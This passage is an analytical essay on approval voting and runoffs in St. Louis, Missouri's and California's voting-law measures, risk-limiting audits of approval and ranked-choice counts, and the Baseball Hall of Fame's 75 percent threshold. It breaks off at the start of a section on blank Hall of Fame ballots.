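The vote totals are from Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri (2025)*. The approval shares use ballot counts of 44,571 for 2021 and 34,945 for 2025, from approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021) and *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025). Voters marked an average of 1.56 names in 2021 and 1.40 in 2025, when 67 percent marked only one.

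The candidate who led the primary won the runoff in both years. The same happened in the 2025 race for comptroller, where Donna Baringer led Darlene Green by 49.6 to 48.0 percent in March and won by 51.5 to 48.5 in April, according to Ballotpedia's *City elections in St. Louis, Missouri (2025)*. In 2021, Jones's lead shrank from 10.6 points to 3.9. If the city had required a minimum margin of 5 points, she would have met it in March and missed it in April.

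Ballotpedia's page on the mayoral race uses a different denominator for each year. It lists Jones at 33.19 percent in the 2025 primary, a share of ballots, and 36.4 percent in the 2021 primary, a share of marks. These figures differ by about 3 points, but her share of ballots fell by nearly 24 points.

### What the runoff adds

Voters in a runoff choose between two candidates, so one of them gets more than half the votes unless the result is nearly tied and write-in votes keep both from a majority (there were 319 write-in votes in April 2021). A runoff can therefore fill an office that an approval threshold would leave empty. Neither Baringer nor Green had the approval of half the primary voters, yet Baringer won the runoff with a majority.

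A city can hold a runoff after every primary, as in St. Louis, only when no candidate reaches a threshold, or not at all, as in Fargo's approval elections. In the 1,000-ballot example, A had 540 approvals and B had 500, but B would beat A head to head by 490 to 470 on the ranked ballots. The table applies the three designs to that example and to the St. Louis contests.

| Contest | Always a runoff | Runoff only if nobody reaches 50% | No runoff |
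|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-ballot example | B | A, with 54% | A |
| Same example plus 100 blank ballots | B | B, because A has only 49.1% | A |
| Mayor, 2021 | Jones | Jones, in March | Jones |
| Mayor, 2025 | Spencer | Spencer, in March | Spencer |
| Comptroller, 2025 | Baringer | Baringer, after a runoff | Baringer |

The three designs would have elected the same people in St. Louis, assuming voters had marked their ballots the same way under each. They give different results in the example because a runoff collects the preferences of the 440 voters who marked both A and B or neither.

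Near the threshold, a few votes can decide whether a conditional runoff is held. In the example, 100 people who leave the contest blank change the winner from A to B if the rules count blanks as ballots cast and those people also don't vote in the runoff. Baringer was about 130 approvals short of 50 percent in March. With those approvals she would have won outright, without a runoff against Green, who was less than 2 points behind.

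A conditional runoff would also have given the decision to fewer people, since the April electorate was 31 percent larger than the March one in 2021 and 43 percent larger in 2025. St. Louis Magazine's *Tishaura Jones and Cara Spencer are moving on* puts turnout in the March 2021 primary at 22 percent of the 201,352 registered voters. Jones's 25,388 approvals came from 12.6 percent of registered voters, so an approval quorum of 15 percent would have blocked her even though 57 percent of primary voters approved of her.

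The five weeks between the rounds also give people time to reconsider. In 2025 Mayor Jones predicted that higher turnout would help her, and Megan Green, the president of the Board of Aldermen, expected much of Butler's support to move to Jones. However, 61 percent of Butler's March voters had also approved Spencer, and only 27 percent had approved Jones. Jones did gain some ground between the rounds. Spencer led by 71 percent to 29 among voters who had marked exactly one of the two finalists in March, and she won by 64 to 36 in April. It is unclear whether the difference came from new voters or from people who had marked both or neither.

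The primary is unnecessary when two or fewer candidates file, because all of them would advance to the runoff. St. Louis canceled it in five wards in 2025 for this reason.

### One bloc can take both places

Suppose a fifth candidate, A2, joins the example and is so similar to A that the same 540 voters approve both. A and A2 now have 540 approvals each, and B, with 500, misses the runoff. B would have beaten A in the runoff, but now A or A2 will win, only because A2 entered.

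Delemazure, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Approval with Runoff*, study this problem for a family of rules that pick two finalists from approval ballots. They call a rule clone-proof if adding a near-copy of a candidate never changes the outcome, except that the copy may win instead of the original. Top-two approval fails this test. In their model, voters are spread along a left-right line and approve every candidate within a certain distance, and top-two approval tends to select two similar centrists.

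One remedy is to subtract something for ballots that mark both finalists. Let S(x) be the number of ballots that mark x, and S(xy) the number that mark both x and y. The rule then chooses the pair with the highest value of

S(x) + S(y) − α·S(xy).

If α is 0, the formula is the St. Louis rule. If α is 1, it gives the number of voters who approved at least one finalist. In the example, A and A2 score 1,080 with α at 0, against 1,040 for A and B. With α at 1, A and A2 score 540, while A and B score 800 because 240 voters approved both. This puts B back in the runoff, which B wins.

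If the rule subtracts for overlap, an extra approval can hurt the candidate who receives it by bringing in a different opponent, which can't happen under the St. Louis rule. If someone who had marked only B also marks A, the pair A and B becomes less attractive, C may take B's place, and A may lose to C. Delemazure and colleagues prove that no rule in the family can avoid this problem and also be clone-proof, even under a weaker definition that sets aside cases where every non-blank ballot marks the same candidate.

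They also applied the rules to approval polls from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2017. In three of the six samples, the St. Louis rule and the rule with α at 1 chose different finalists. For the town of Crolles in 2017, the St. Louis rule would have sent Emmanuel Macron and the left-wing Jean-Luc Mélenchon to the runoff. With α at 1, Macron would have faced the far-right Marine Le Pen, as he did in the real election.

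The 2025 St. Louis ballots show no sign that one bloc of voters chose both finalists. Only 13 percent of Spencer's supporters also approved Jones. Based on the ballot patterns in Electorama's *St. Louis 2025 Mayoral Election*, 32,313 of the 34,945 voters who marked anyone, or 92 percent, approved at least one of the two. The next highest share for any pair was 78 percent, for Spencer and Butler. Spencer and Jones would therefore have been the finalists with α at 0, 1/2 or 1.

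The 2021 primary is harder to judge. The Center for Election Science's *St. Louis voters use new approval voting system in March primary election* attributes the success of Jones and Spencer to a preference for "a more progressive brand of politics". If that is right, Reed, who missed the runoff by 3,473 approvals, left supporters who had to choose in April between two candidates of the same wing. But the totals don't show how many people marked both finalists. The number could be as low as 1,476, in which case the finalists had almost separate followings, or as high as 20,659, which is all of Spencer's supporters, in which case one bloc took both places.

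Aldridge, who is now an alderman, told The Beacon (2024) that approval voting had ended an old tactic in which interest groups encouraged people to run in order to split a rival's vote. That is plausible as long as voters mark both of the similar candidates, as most of Butler's voters did with Butler and Spencer. But the clone example suggests that approval voting gives a group whose supporters reliably mark two names a reason to enter a second candidate of its own and try to take both places in the April runoff. This would backfire in a choose-one primary, because the two candidates would divide the group's votes.

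### Approving a weak opponent

Voters can also try to choose their favorite's runoff opponent by voting for a weak rival. In a choose-one primary this is risky because it takes a vote from the favorite, but on an approval ballot the voter can mark both.

In the example, A loses the runoff to B. Suppose A would beat C. If 191 of the 300 people who marked A but not B added a mark for C, C would pass B by 501 to 500, and A would face C in the runoff and win. The tactic takes almost two-thirds of that group here, but it needs far fewer voters when the race for second place is close.

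The runoff removes one of the worries that Fargo voters had. If two candidates are certain to be the finalists, a voter can mark both without hurting either, because the voter can still choose between them in April. The risk is instead in the contest between second and third place.

Delemazure and colleagues prove that no sensible rule for choosing the finalists can eliminate this kind of strategy. They call a rule sensible if a candidate cannot win when every voter prefers a particular rival and that rival is approved by all of the candidate's approvers plus at least one other voter. Strategy can affect all but one of the nine rules they compare, and that one ignores the approval ballots. They also cite simulations by James Green-Armytage and Nicolaus Tideman, in which top-two approval did slightly better overall than a choose-one primary with a runoff, but did worse on resistance to strategy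 and on how well the finalists represented the voters. The simulated voters approved every candidate they liked more than the average of the field. In St. Louis most people marked one name, so the result may not apply there.

Judging by the 2025 ballots, few of Spencer's supporters tried the tactic. Butler would have been a weaker runoff opponent for her than Jones. Spencer led Butler by 18,553 to 3,428 among voters who marked only one of those two, and she led Jones by 20,701 to 8,487 on the same measure. Butler needed 2,912 more approvals to replace Jones in the runoff, equal to one in five of the 14,588 people who marked Spencer alone. Spencer's lead was so large that her supporters had little to gain from the tactic.

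Still, voters who approved Spencer decided whom she faced in the runoff. Jones got 3,125 of her approvals from voters who also approved Spencer, and without those approvals she would have finished 214 behind Butler. Some of these voters may have preferred Jones, others may have found both acceptable, and a few may have wanted Spencer to face an unpopular mayor, but their ballots would look the same in all three cases.

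### Missouri's exception for the city

In November 2024 Missouri voters passed Amendment 7. KCUR's *Missouri passes Amendment 7 to ban ranked choice and non-citizen voting* (2024) describes Missouri as the 11th state to ban ranked-choice or approval voting. The amendment's full text, in the Missouri Senate's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 78* (2024), prohibits ranking and gives each voter as many votes for an office as there are seats to fill. Each voter therefore has one vote for mayor, which rules out approval ballots. A separate section allows only one candidate per party to advance from a primary.

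Each section exempts nonpartisan municipal elections in a city that already had a suitable ordinance on November 5, 2024. Neither exemption names St. Louis, but the city's system was the reason for both. Ben Baker, who sponsored the ban in the Missouri House, told Michigan Public (2024) that exempting the city was part of a compromise to get the measure through the legislature. North Dakota's ban did not exempt Fargo.

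The amendment is loosely drafted. Its first exception applies where an ordinance lets people cast "more than a single vote for each issue or candidate", but an approval ballot gives each candidate at most one vote, so read literally, the exception doesn't describe the St. Louis system. The summary on the statewide ballot had a similar problem, because it referred to limiting voters to a single vote per candidate, which approval voting already does. The city still used approval ballots in March 2025, four months after the amendment passed.

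Local law also protects the system. Since April 2022, the aldermen have needed a public vote to change the voting method, a requirement that 69 percent of voters approved, according to Ballotpedia's *St. Louis, Missouri, Proposition R*. The City of St. Louis' *Ordinance 72106* (2026) puts to voters a proposal to extend the top-two system to special elections for alderman, which follow different rules under the city charter.

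### California's proposal

California Approves filed its initiative, the Approval Voting for Primary Elections Act (number 26-0006), on September 11, 2026, three months after the 61-candidate primary for governor. California already has a top-two primary, and the measure would change only how many names a voter may mark. It would apply to primaries for state and congressional office, but not to presidential primaries or general elections.

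The initiative would change ordinary law, not the state constitution, according to Winger. Supporters are aiming for the November 2028 ballot and have 180 days from the date of the state's official summary, until about mid-May 2027, to collect the 546,651 signatures.

California Approves claims that the change would need no new voting machines, software or ballot design, would add no administrative cost for counties, and would not delay results, because officials would add up the marks for each candidate as they do now. The group gives no cost figures. Fargo counted its approval ballots on its existing machines, which supports the claim about machines. Reporting may be harder, because counties would need to know how many people voted in each race to publish approval shares, and Fargo's equipment couldn't provide that number. They wouldn't need it to find the top two. State law provides for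 a fiscal estimate by the Department of Finance and the Legislative Analyst's Office, which would be a better guide to cost than the campaign's statements.

California Approves' *Approval Primary Reform* also promises voters "No Tradeoffs" and says they never have to abandon their favorite to block the candidate they fear. Top-two approval can't guarantee this. Marking a favorite never hurts the favorite's own chances, but it can push a compromise candidate out of the runoff. If the favorite then loses to the feared candidate, but the compromise would have beaten that candidate, the voter would have done better to leave the favorite unmarked. Marking both the favorite and the compromise can keep the favorite out of the runoff, and with dozens of candidates the race for second place could be close.

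Party loyalty could matter more in California than in St. Louis, where both finalists were Democrats. Suppose 55 percent of voters mark every candidate of one party and 45 percent mark every candidate of the other. Both finalists then come from the larger party, however many candidates it runs. If each voter could mark only one candidate, the larger party could instead be shut out of the runoff. With ten equally popular candidates, it would get 5.5 percent for each, and two candidates from the smaller party with 22.5 percent each would take both places.

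## San Francisco's 2019 audit trial: checking a ranked count and an approval count

After the votes are added up, officials may recount the paper ballots by hand or check a random sample of them against the reported result. Approval ballots are much simpler to add up than ranked ballots, but the type of ballot makes less difference to the sampling. The best evidence of this comes from San Francisco, where researchers and election officials tried a sample audit of a ranked contest for district attorney in 2019.

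### Adding up precinct totals

Approval counts are summable, so the city can find the winner by adding up short lists of totals from the polling places. If the rules include an approval threshold or a margin in percentage points, each list also needs the number of people who voted in the contest. Anyone who has the precinct sheets can redo the addition.

Instant-runoff counts are not summable, because first-choice totals don't determine the winner. In the 2023 mayoral election in Boulder, Colorado, Bob Yates led Aaron Brockett by 14,271 first choices to 11,504 (RCVis, *Boulder Mayor*, 2023), but Brockett won after officials eliminated the other two candidates and transferred their ballots. A precinct could report how many people cast each possible ranking, but four candidates allow 64 rankings, including partial ones, and ten allow 9,864,100.

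Once a city has pooled the rankings, the winner depends on how the tally software is configured. In November 2022 Oakland used ranked ballots to elect its District 4 school board member, and Alameda County certified Nick Resnick as the winner on December 8. Ballotpedia's *Tallying error in Oakland, Calif., led to inaccurate election results* (2023) reports that the county's registrar of voters acknowledged on December 28 that the certified result was wrong. Mike Hutchinson, who had finished third, was the real winner. The registrar blamed the tally system's configuration in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Election error in Alameda County names new winner in District 4 race*. When a voter left a ranking blank, the system should have moved on to the next one. In what appears to be the original count, on RCVis' *Oakland 2022 District 4 School Director* (2022), Hutchinson trailed the second-placed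 candidate by only 41 votes in the first round, so a few mishandled ballots were enough to eliminate him too early. The error changed no other outcome, according to the registrar's notice in Oakland North (2023).

An approval count has no transfer rule, but the maximum number of marks can still be set wrongly. A machine left on "vote for one" would reject every ballot with two marks as an overvote. The precinct totals would still add up, so people would discover the mistake only by looking at ballots.

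### Recounting by hand

Ranked ballots can be counted by hand. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (Ek, Stark and colleagues, 2023) notes that Australia counts most of its lower-house contests this way and keeps no electronic record of the votes. Counters sort the ballots into piles by first choice and redistribute a candidate's pile when that candidate is eliminated, while scrutineers check each step.

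A ranked recount takes about as much work as an approval recount. In the earlier example, counters would sort 1,000 ranked ballots into piles and then move D's 100 and C's 250, for 1,350 placements. The same voters' approval ballots have 1,470 marks, and sorting them into piles doesn't help because a ballot with two marks belongs in two piles. The ranked recount is harder to coordinate because the polling places have to go through the rounds together, whereas approval counters can work at their own pace.

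It is also harder to tell how close a ranked result was. *Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 60 ballots in which Dee beats Ali by 30 to 26 in the last round. Changing one ballot could make Ali the winner, although the last-round lead suggests that even a tie would take two. If one voter who ranked Bob, Cal and Dee had left out Bob, Bob would go out first instead of Cal, Dee would go out next, and Ali would win by 41 to 19. In an approval contest, the smallest number of misread ballots that could produce a tie is half the lead.

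Such cases are uncommon. *Improving the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive Audits of IRV Elections* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2024) calculated the true margin for 109 real instant-runoff contests. The last-round margin was larger than the true margin in eight of them.

### Auditing a random sample

A full recount is expensive and, for most contests, unnecessary. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count all the paper ballots by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong winner, so an audit with a 5 percent limit corrects a wrong result at least 95 percent of the time. It never overturns a correct result. The audit checks only who won, not the exact totals.

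Colorado was the first state to require risk-limiting audits, starting in 2017, according to Boulder County's *2023 Coordinated Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit* (2023). About 15 states now require or authorize them. If someone has added, removed or altered paper ballots, even a perfect audit will confirm the result the tampered ballots give.

Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, developed the method that San Francisco used. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark 2020) shows that auditors can check many voting methods by testing whether the average of a list of numbers is greater than 1/2. The method is called SHANGRLA, after the title's initials. Auditors write down assertions about the ballots that together imply that the reported winner won. For each assertion, they give every ballot a score of zero or more, chosen so that the average exceeds 1/2 exactly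 when the assertion is true.

For the assertion that one candidate has more approvals than another, the score is

(w − l + 1)/2

where w is 1 if the ballot marks the reported winner and 0 if not, and l is the same for the loser. A ballot that marks only the winner scores 1, a ballot that marks only the loser scores 0, and a ballot that marks both or neither scores 1/2. In the 1,000-ballot example, these groups have 300, 260 and 440 ballots. The scores add up to 300 + 220 = 520, and their average is 0.52. Doubling the average and subtracting 1 gives back A's lead of 4 points.

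Choose-one contests use the same scores. A contest with one winner among four candidates needs three assertions, one for each loser. With K winners among C candidates, there are K(C − K) assertions, so Fargo's two-seat commission races with seven candidates would have needed ten.

To estimate how many ballots auditors have to read, we can multiply the example by 100, giving 100,000 ballots, with 54,000 approvals for A and 50,000 for B. We assume that the scanners keep a record of each ballot and that officials can find the matching paper. In a comparison audit, auditors draw ballots at random and compare each paper with its record.

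If A did not really win, the records must overstate A's lead by at least 4,000. One wrong record can add at most two votes to the lead, when the paper marks only B and the record shows only A. At least 2,000 records, or 2 percent, would therefore have to be wrong. The chance of drawing n ballots and finding no wrong records is at most 0.98<sup>n</sup>, which drops below 5 percent at n = 149. Stark's formula gives the same number when every paper matches its record. The number of ballots cast hardly matters, so a contest with ten million ballots and the same 4-point lead would also need a sample of about 149.

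For a 5 percent risk limit, the sample is roughly 3 divided by the share of ballots that would have to be wrong to change the outcome, or 6 divided by the lead. Auditors usually draw somewhat more, because in the simplest version of the test a single ballot with the worst kind of error wipes out all the evidence. One of Stark's tests avoids this by adding a small constant to every score. A constant of 0.1 raises the sample from 149 to 178.

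A city whose machines can't link records to paper ballots can audit only by reading the sampled ballots, a method called ballot polling. In the example, 44 percent of the ballots score 1/2 and give no evidence either way, and the rest favor A by only 300 to 260, so auditors would need to sample about 2,100 ballots on average.

The other two assertions add no work. A leads C by 23 points and D by 42, so 25 and 13 matching ballots would be enough, and auditors can use the same sample for all three. They also don't have to tighten the risk limit, because the audit stops early only if every assertion passes, so a false one still has at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

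### The San Francisco trial

Ranked contests fit the same framework once someone has found the right assertions. *You can do RLAs for IRV* (Blom, Conway and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which was the first for an instant-runoff election. In the November 2019 race for district attorney, Chesa Boudin beat Suzy Loftus by 86,696 votes to 83,865 after the other two candidates, Leif Dautch and Nancy Tung, were eliminated.

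The trial covered only mailed ballots, because the city's system could not match records to paper for ballots cast at polling places. Loftus had won among the mailed ballots, so the auditors tested whether she would have been elected on those ballots alone. They learned how well the procedure works, but did not check whether Boudin had really won the election.

There are 24 possible elimination orders for four candidates, with the winner listed last. Loftus wins in six of them, so the auditors had to rule out the other 18. They didn't need to establish which of the six was correct.

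One assertion can rule out several elimination orders. For example, auditors can test the assertion that Loftus is not eliminated next once Dautch and Tung are out. They score a ballot 1 if it ranks Loftus above Boudin or ranks Loftus but not Boudin, 0 if the reverse, and 1/2 if it ranks neither. When more than two candidates are left, auditors only need to show that Loftus has more votes than at least one of the others, since she then can't be in last place.

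A program called RAIRE used the electronic records to produce 11 assertions of this kind. Seven of them state that Loftus is not the next candidate eliminated, one for each set of rivals who might have been eliminated before her. Those sets contain none, one or two of her three rivals. These seven assertions would have been enough, because Loftus can lose only by being eliminated at one of those points. The other four concern Boudin and Tung.

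Blom and colleagues also give an alternative set of five assertions, based on preliminary results. It uses a more powerful kind of assertion, which compares Loftus's first choices with all the ballots that mention Dautch without ranking Loftus above him. While she is still in the race, her total cannot fall below the first number and his cannot rise above the second. If the first is larger, he can never overtake her, so auditors can discard every elimination order in which she goes out before him.

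The auditors drew 200 ballots and confirmed all 11 assertions with a measured risk of 0.003, below the limit of 0.05. Three pairs of people entered the votes in less than an hour. The trial took fewer than six person-hours, not counting fetching the paper ballots.

An approval contest with four candidates would have needed three assertions, which auditors could have found without a program. Having fewer assertions doesn't make the sample smaller, because auditors draw as many ballots as the closest assertion requires. Testing 11 assertions on a ballot also takes the software no longer than testing three. Blom and colleagues conclude that ranked audits need not take longer than others and are "just a little harder to understand". In a later paper on auditing complex elections, some of the same researchers report that instant-runoff contests don't have small margins more often than choose-one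 contests.

Their conclusion is convincing for cities that can link each record to its paper, as the trial did. Blom and colleagues acknowledge that a ranked audit is more likely than a choose-one audit with the same margin to end in a needless full hand count, because it tests several assertions at once and any of them may fail by bad luck. An approval audit with four candidates shares part of this problem because it tests three assertions at once. But those assertions are all true exactly when the reported winner won, while a ranked audit can include a false assertion even when the right person won. A false assertion usually leads to a full count.

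The trial also included a step that would probably have caught the Oakland error. Before anyone drew a ballot, a separate program recounted the electronic records and compared its winner with the official one. In Oakland, such a program would have shown Hutchinson as the winner if it had handled blank rankings correctly.

To audit the whole contest, San Francisco would have had to include the polling-place ballots. The best solution would be to store them so that officials can find the paper ballot for each record without learning who cast it. Otherwise, auditors could check whole batches of ballots, or combine a comparison audit of the mailed ballots with ballot polling for the rest. Both alternatives would probably require reading more ballots.

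Boulder County completed an official risk-limiting audit of the city of Boulder's ranked contest for mayor on November 20, 2023, according to the county's *Official results for 2023 coordinated election posted following successful risk limiting audit* (2023). The Ranked Choice Voting Resource Center's *Celebrating the Country's First RCV Risk-Limiting Audit with Stephanie Gnoza* (2024) calls it the first for a ranked-choice election.

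### Ranked ballots without electronic records

RAIRE chooses its assertions from the electronic records, so it can't be used where people count ballots by hand. Ek, Stark and colleagues' 2023 method, AWAIRE, chooses them during the audit. Each elimination order that would elect someone other than the reported winner can be the true one only if several conditions hold. As auditors read more ballots, AWAIRE puts more weight on whichever of these conditions looks most doubtful.

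The test works like a series of bets. Auditors start with one dollar for each wrong order and bet against that order with every ballot they draw. If the order is actually the true one, the odds are fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5 percent. The audit can stop once the total for every wrong order has reached 20 dollars.

The first version could handle only six candidates, which allow 600 wrong orders. The 2024 version starts with the last round and considers earlier rounds only when necessary. It has worked on a real contest with 36 candidates and on artificial ones with 55. The table gives average sample sizes from Ek and colleagues' simulations of ballot-polling audits at a 5 percent risk limit. The first five contests are from New South Wales.

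| Contest | Candidates | Ballots cast | Share that would have to be wrong | Sample without records | Sample with accurate records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lismore | 6 | 47,208 | 0.44% | 27,204 | 27,186 |
| Monaro | 5 | 46,236 | 2.43% | 3,446 | 2,850 |
| Auburn | 6 | 44,011 | 5.15% | 794 | 539 |
| Maroubra | 5 | 46,533 | 10.1% | 286 | 143 |
| Cessnock | 5 | 45,942 | 20.0% | 110 | 36 |
| San Francisco mayor, 2007 | 18 | 149,465 | 34.0% | 60 | 16 |

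In the right-hand column, RAIRE uses the records to pick assertions, but auditors still don't compare individual ballots with their records. Using the records this way reduces the sample by a few hundred ballots at most in these contests, while the closeness of the result changes it by thousands. An approval contest as close as Monaro would need a sample of only about 120 ballots if auditors compared each one with its record.

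An audit that uses inaccurate records can need a larger sample than one that uses none. For the Strathfield contest, with 46,644 ballots, the researchers relabeled the candidates so that the records named the right winner but the wrong order of elimination. RAIRE's average sample rose from 5,626 ballots to about 45,000, almost a full count. AWAIRE without records needed 6,491 in both cases.

### Counts that still have no efficient audit

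The single transferable vote, the multi-seat version of instant runoff, is difficult to audit. Candidates win a seat by reaching a quota, and their surplus votes pass to the voters' next choices at a reduced value. Ek and colleagues (2025) list single transferable vote elections with more than two seats among those without an efficient audit, along with certain elections that compare candidates in pairs.

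In 2012, for example, Ward 9 of Perth and Kinross in Scotland elected three councillors with a quota of 923 votes. Heitzmann (2026), in *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections*, reports that Henry Anderson reached the quota in the third round with 923.37 votes. If he had fallen short, he would have collected more votes before reaching it and had a larger surplus, and his party colleague Wilma Lumsden would have won the last seat instead of Alan Jack. One ballot could have changed who won, so only a full recount could confirm the result.

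Some close calls don't affect who wins, and auditors must identify which ones they can ignore. In Portland, Oregon, two candidates for the city council in 2024 tied for last place in the sixth round with 1,141 votes each, and either could have been eliminated first without changing who won.

Blom, Ek and colleagues (2025), in *3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections*, tested an audit method on more than 500 three- and four-seat Scottish contests in which someone won a seat in the first round. The method's chance of confirming every winner fell sharply as the number of seats rose, but it could often confirm most of them. Heitzmann's *STV Audit Graphs* (2026) proposes mapping every path the count could take if a limited number of ballots were wrong. If all the paths end with the same winners, auditors only have to confirm that the true count stays on the map. For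 a Senate election in the Australian state of Victoria, with 4.1 million ballots and 65 candidates, the map shows that at least 11,500 ballots would have to change to alter the result.

Auditors can use a bound like that by testing whether fewer than 11,500 records differ from their paper ballots. If every sampled ballot matched its record, a sample of about 1,070 would be enough. Ek and colleagues warn that this kind of test treats every discrepancy as if it hurt the winners, even one that helped them, so a few harmless errors can require a much larger sample.

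Approval voting avoids all of this when it fills several seats, because the order in which candidates win makes no difference to the totals.

### Auditing a threshold or a minimum margin

An added condition gives auditors more to confirm. Blom, Budurushi and colleagues (2021), in *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections*, provide a recipe for any condition that requires a sum over all ballots to be greater than zero. Let g be what one ballot adds to the sum, and a the lowest value that g can take. The score is then

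(g − a)/(−2a)

A ballot with the lowest possible g scores 0, and a ballot that adds nothing to the sum scores 1/2.

The scores for approval ballots follow directly:

- **A's approval share is above f.** Each ballot adds w − f, and the lowest value is −f. The score is w/(2f).
- **A's lead over B is above d.** Each ballot adds w − l − d, and the lowest value is −(1 + d). The score is (w − l + 1)/(2(1 + d)).
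- **A's lead over B is below d.** Each ballot adds d − w + l, and the lowest value is −(1 − d). The score is (1 − w + l)/(2(1 − d)).

When d = 0, the second score is the same as the score for an ordinary win. Here f and d are shares of the ballots, but Blom and colleagues measure d as a share of all votes on the ballots, which for approval voting means all marks. The choice can change the result. A's lead over B is 4% of ballots but only 2.7% of marks, so A meets a 3% minimum only if the lead is measured as a share of ballots.

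The table applies these scores to the 100,000 ballots, with a 5 percent risk limit and no errors in the sample.

| Assertion | Distance from the limit | Records that would have to be wrong | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has more approvals than B | 4,000 votes above | 2,000 | 149 |
| A's approval share is above 50% | 4,000 votes above | 4,000 | 74 |
| A's lead is above 3 points | 1,000 votes above | 500 | 598 |
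| A's lead is below 5 points | 1,000 votes below | 500 | 598 |

Confirming that A passed a 50 percent threshold would take half as many ballots as confirming that A won, although A's margin is 4,000 votes in both cases. This is because one wrong record can change A's lead by two votes but A's own score by only one. The 149 ballots that confirm the win would also confirm the threshold, so the auditors would not need to check any more ballots if this election had one.

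With a minimum margin, auditors have to check more ballots here. If the minimum is 5 points and the fallback is a runoff, they have to confirm that neither A nor B leads the other by 5 points and that both beat C and D. Confirming the first part takes about four times as many ballots as confirming A's win would have taken without the minimum. The increase can be much larger when the lead is close to the minimum. If the lead is 5.1 points, confirming the win takes 116 ballots, but confirming that the lead is more than 5 points takes about 6,000.

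Approval thresholds can also make an audit larger. To confirm that a candidate fell short of a threshold f, auditors can use the score (1 − w)/(2(1 − f)), derived the same way. In the 2025 St. Louis primary for comptroller, Green was more than 22 points ahead of Metcalf, so about 25 ballots would have confirmed the two finalists. Baringer was about 130 approvals short of half the 33,667 ballots, so if St. Louis held a runoff only when nobody reached 50 percent, auditors would have needed about 775 ballots to confirm that the runoff was necessary.

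On a larger scale, Blom and colleagues simulated audits of 21 district elections held in Hesse, Germany, in 2016. Parties there win seats in proportion to their votes, and the leftover seats go to the parties with the largest remainders. Confirming the seats that parties had won outright took between 8 and 1,180 ballots. Confirming the leftover seats as well took between 933 and 86,480. In Limburg-Weilburg, that would have taken a full count, because the last remainder to earn a seat was 62 votes ahead of the next one, fewer than the 71 votes a single ballot could carry.

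Auditors also have to use the right score for the type of ballot. Stark's threshold score, which the audit software rlauxe (2025) also uses, is for choose-one contests. It gives a positive result only to ballots that mark the winner and nobody else, and it treats a ballot with two marks as invalid. On approval ballots it would ignore everyone who approved A together with another candidate, whereas the score w/(2f) counts them.

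That score also counts blank ballots in the base, because a blank scores 0. If the rules exclude blanks, auditors should score each one 1/2 instead. With 10,000 blanks added to the example, scoring each blank 0 gives an average of 0.49, which is too low for the audit to confirm that A reached the threshold. Scoring each blank 1/2 raises the average to 0.54, which is high enough.

### What an audit can't confirm about a quorum

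A quorum depends on how many people voted and how many were entitled to vote, and auditors can't get either number by sampling ballots. Even an ordinary audit needs a reliable upper limit on the number of ballots. In an example from the rlauxe documentation, A has 525 votes and B has 475. If someone removes 100 ballots for A and lowers the official total from 1,000 to 900, B is ahead and every remaining ballot matches its record, so the audit finds nothing wrong. Officials can guard against this by comparing the number of ballots with the number of people who signed in to vote.

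With a participation quorum, removing ballots can void an election even if it doesn't change who is ahead. In the example, 100,000 of 240,000 eligible people voted. A 40 percent quorum requires 96,000 ballots, so losing 4,001 would void the result. Adding ballots for any candidate can also make an election meet the quorum when it should have failed.

The voter roll matters as much as the ballots. If the roll leaves out just over 10,000 people who were entitled to vote, true turnout is below the 40 percent quorum and the result should not stand. If the quorum is 50 percent and 40,000 names on the roll belong to people who have died or moved away, the result should stand, even though official turnout is 41.7 percent.

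Auditors need the roll to turn an approval quorum into a threshold. With 240,000 people on the roll, a 20 percent quorum is 48,000 approvals, or 48 percent of the ballots. A has 54 percent, and auditors could confirm that A is above 48 percent by checking 49 ballots. But if the roll should have had 270,000 names, the quorum would be 54,000 approvals, exactly the number A received.

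## The Baseball Hall of Fame: a 75 percent approval threshold

The National Baseball Hall of Fame in Cooperstown, New York, has no fixed number of places. Sportswriters vote each year on recently retired players, and every player named on at least 75 percent of the ballots is elected. Five players met the threshold in the first election, in 1936, and none did in 2021. Fargo and St. Louis, by contrast, had offices to fill, so a threshold that nobody met would have left a seat empty or forced another vote.

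### The writers' ballot

The voters are members of the Baseball Writers' Association of America (BBWAA) who have covered the sport for at least ten years. Under the Baseball Hall of Fame's *BBWAA Election Rules*, each may vote for up to ten listed players, so this is an approval ballot with a cap. Voters are supposed to weigh integrity, sportsmanship and character as well as a player's record, which is why some of the best players in the sport's history have failed to get in.

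A player becomes eligible five years after retiring and can stay on the ballot for up to ten years (15 before a change in 2014). Anyone named on fewer than 5 percent of the ballots drops off immediately.

Both percentages are approval shares of all ballots cast, including blank ones, so a player needs votes on 75 percent of the ballots, rounded up to a whole number. The table gives three results, from BBWAA (2014), BBWAA (2021) and BBWAA (2026).

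| | 2014 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots cast | 571 | 401 | 425 |
| Blank ballots among them | 1 | 14 | 11 |
| Votes needed | 429 | 301 | 319 |
| Elected | Greg Maddux (97.2%), Tom Glavine (91.9%), Frank Thomas (83.7%) | nobody | Carlos Beltrán (84.2%), Andruw Jones (78.4%) |
| Closest miss | Craig Biggio, 427 votes (74.8%) | Curt Schilling, 285 votes (71.1%) | Chase Utley, 251 votes (59.1%) |
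| Votes short | 2 | 16 | 68 |

Biggio's miss tied for the narrowest in the vote's history. His share would round to 75 percent, but the rule doesn't allow rounding. The Baseball Hall of Fame's *2027 BBWAA Hall of Fame Ballot Announced* gives different 2026 totals, 368 for Beltrán and 259 for Utley, but these must be misprints, because they don't match the percentages printed beside them.

### Fourteen blank ballots

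A writer who thinks nobody on the list deserves election can return a blank ballot, and a record 14 did so in 2021. Jaffe (2021), in *Hall of Fame Voters Pitch Another Shutout*, points out that these ballots made it harder for every player to reach 75 percent. The table gives Schilling's share on four possible bases.

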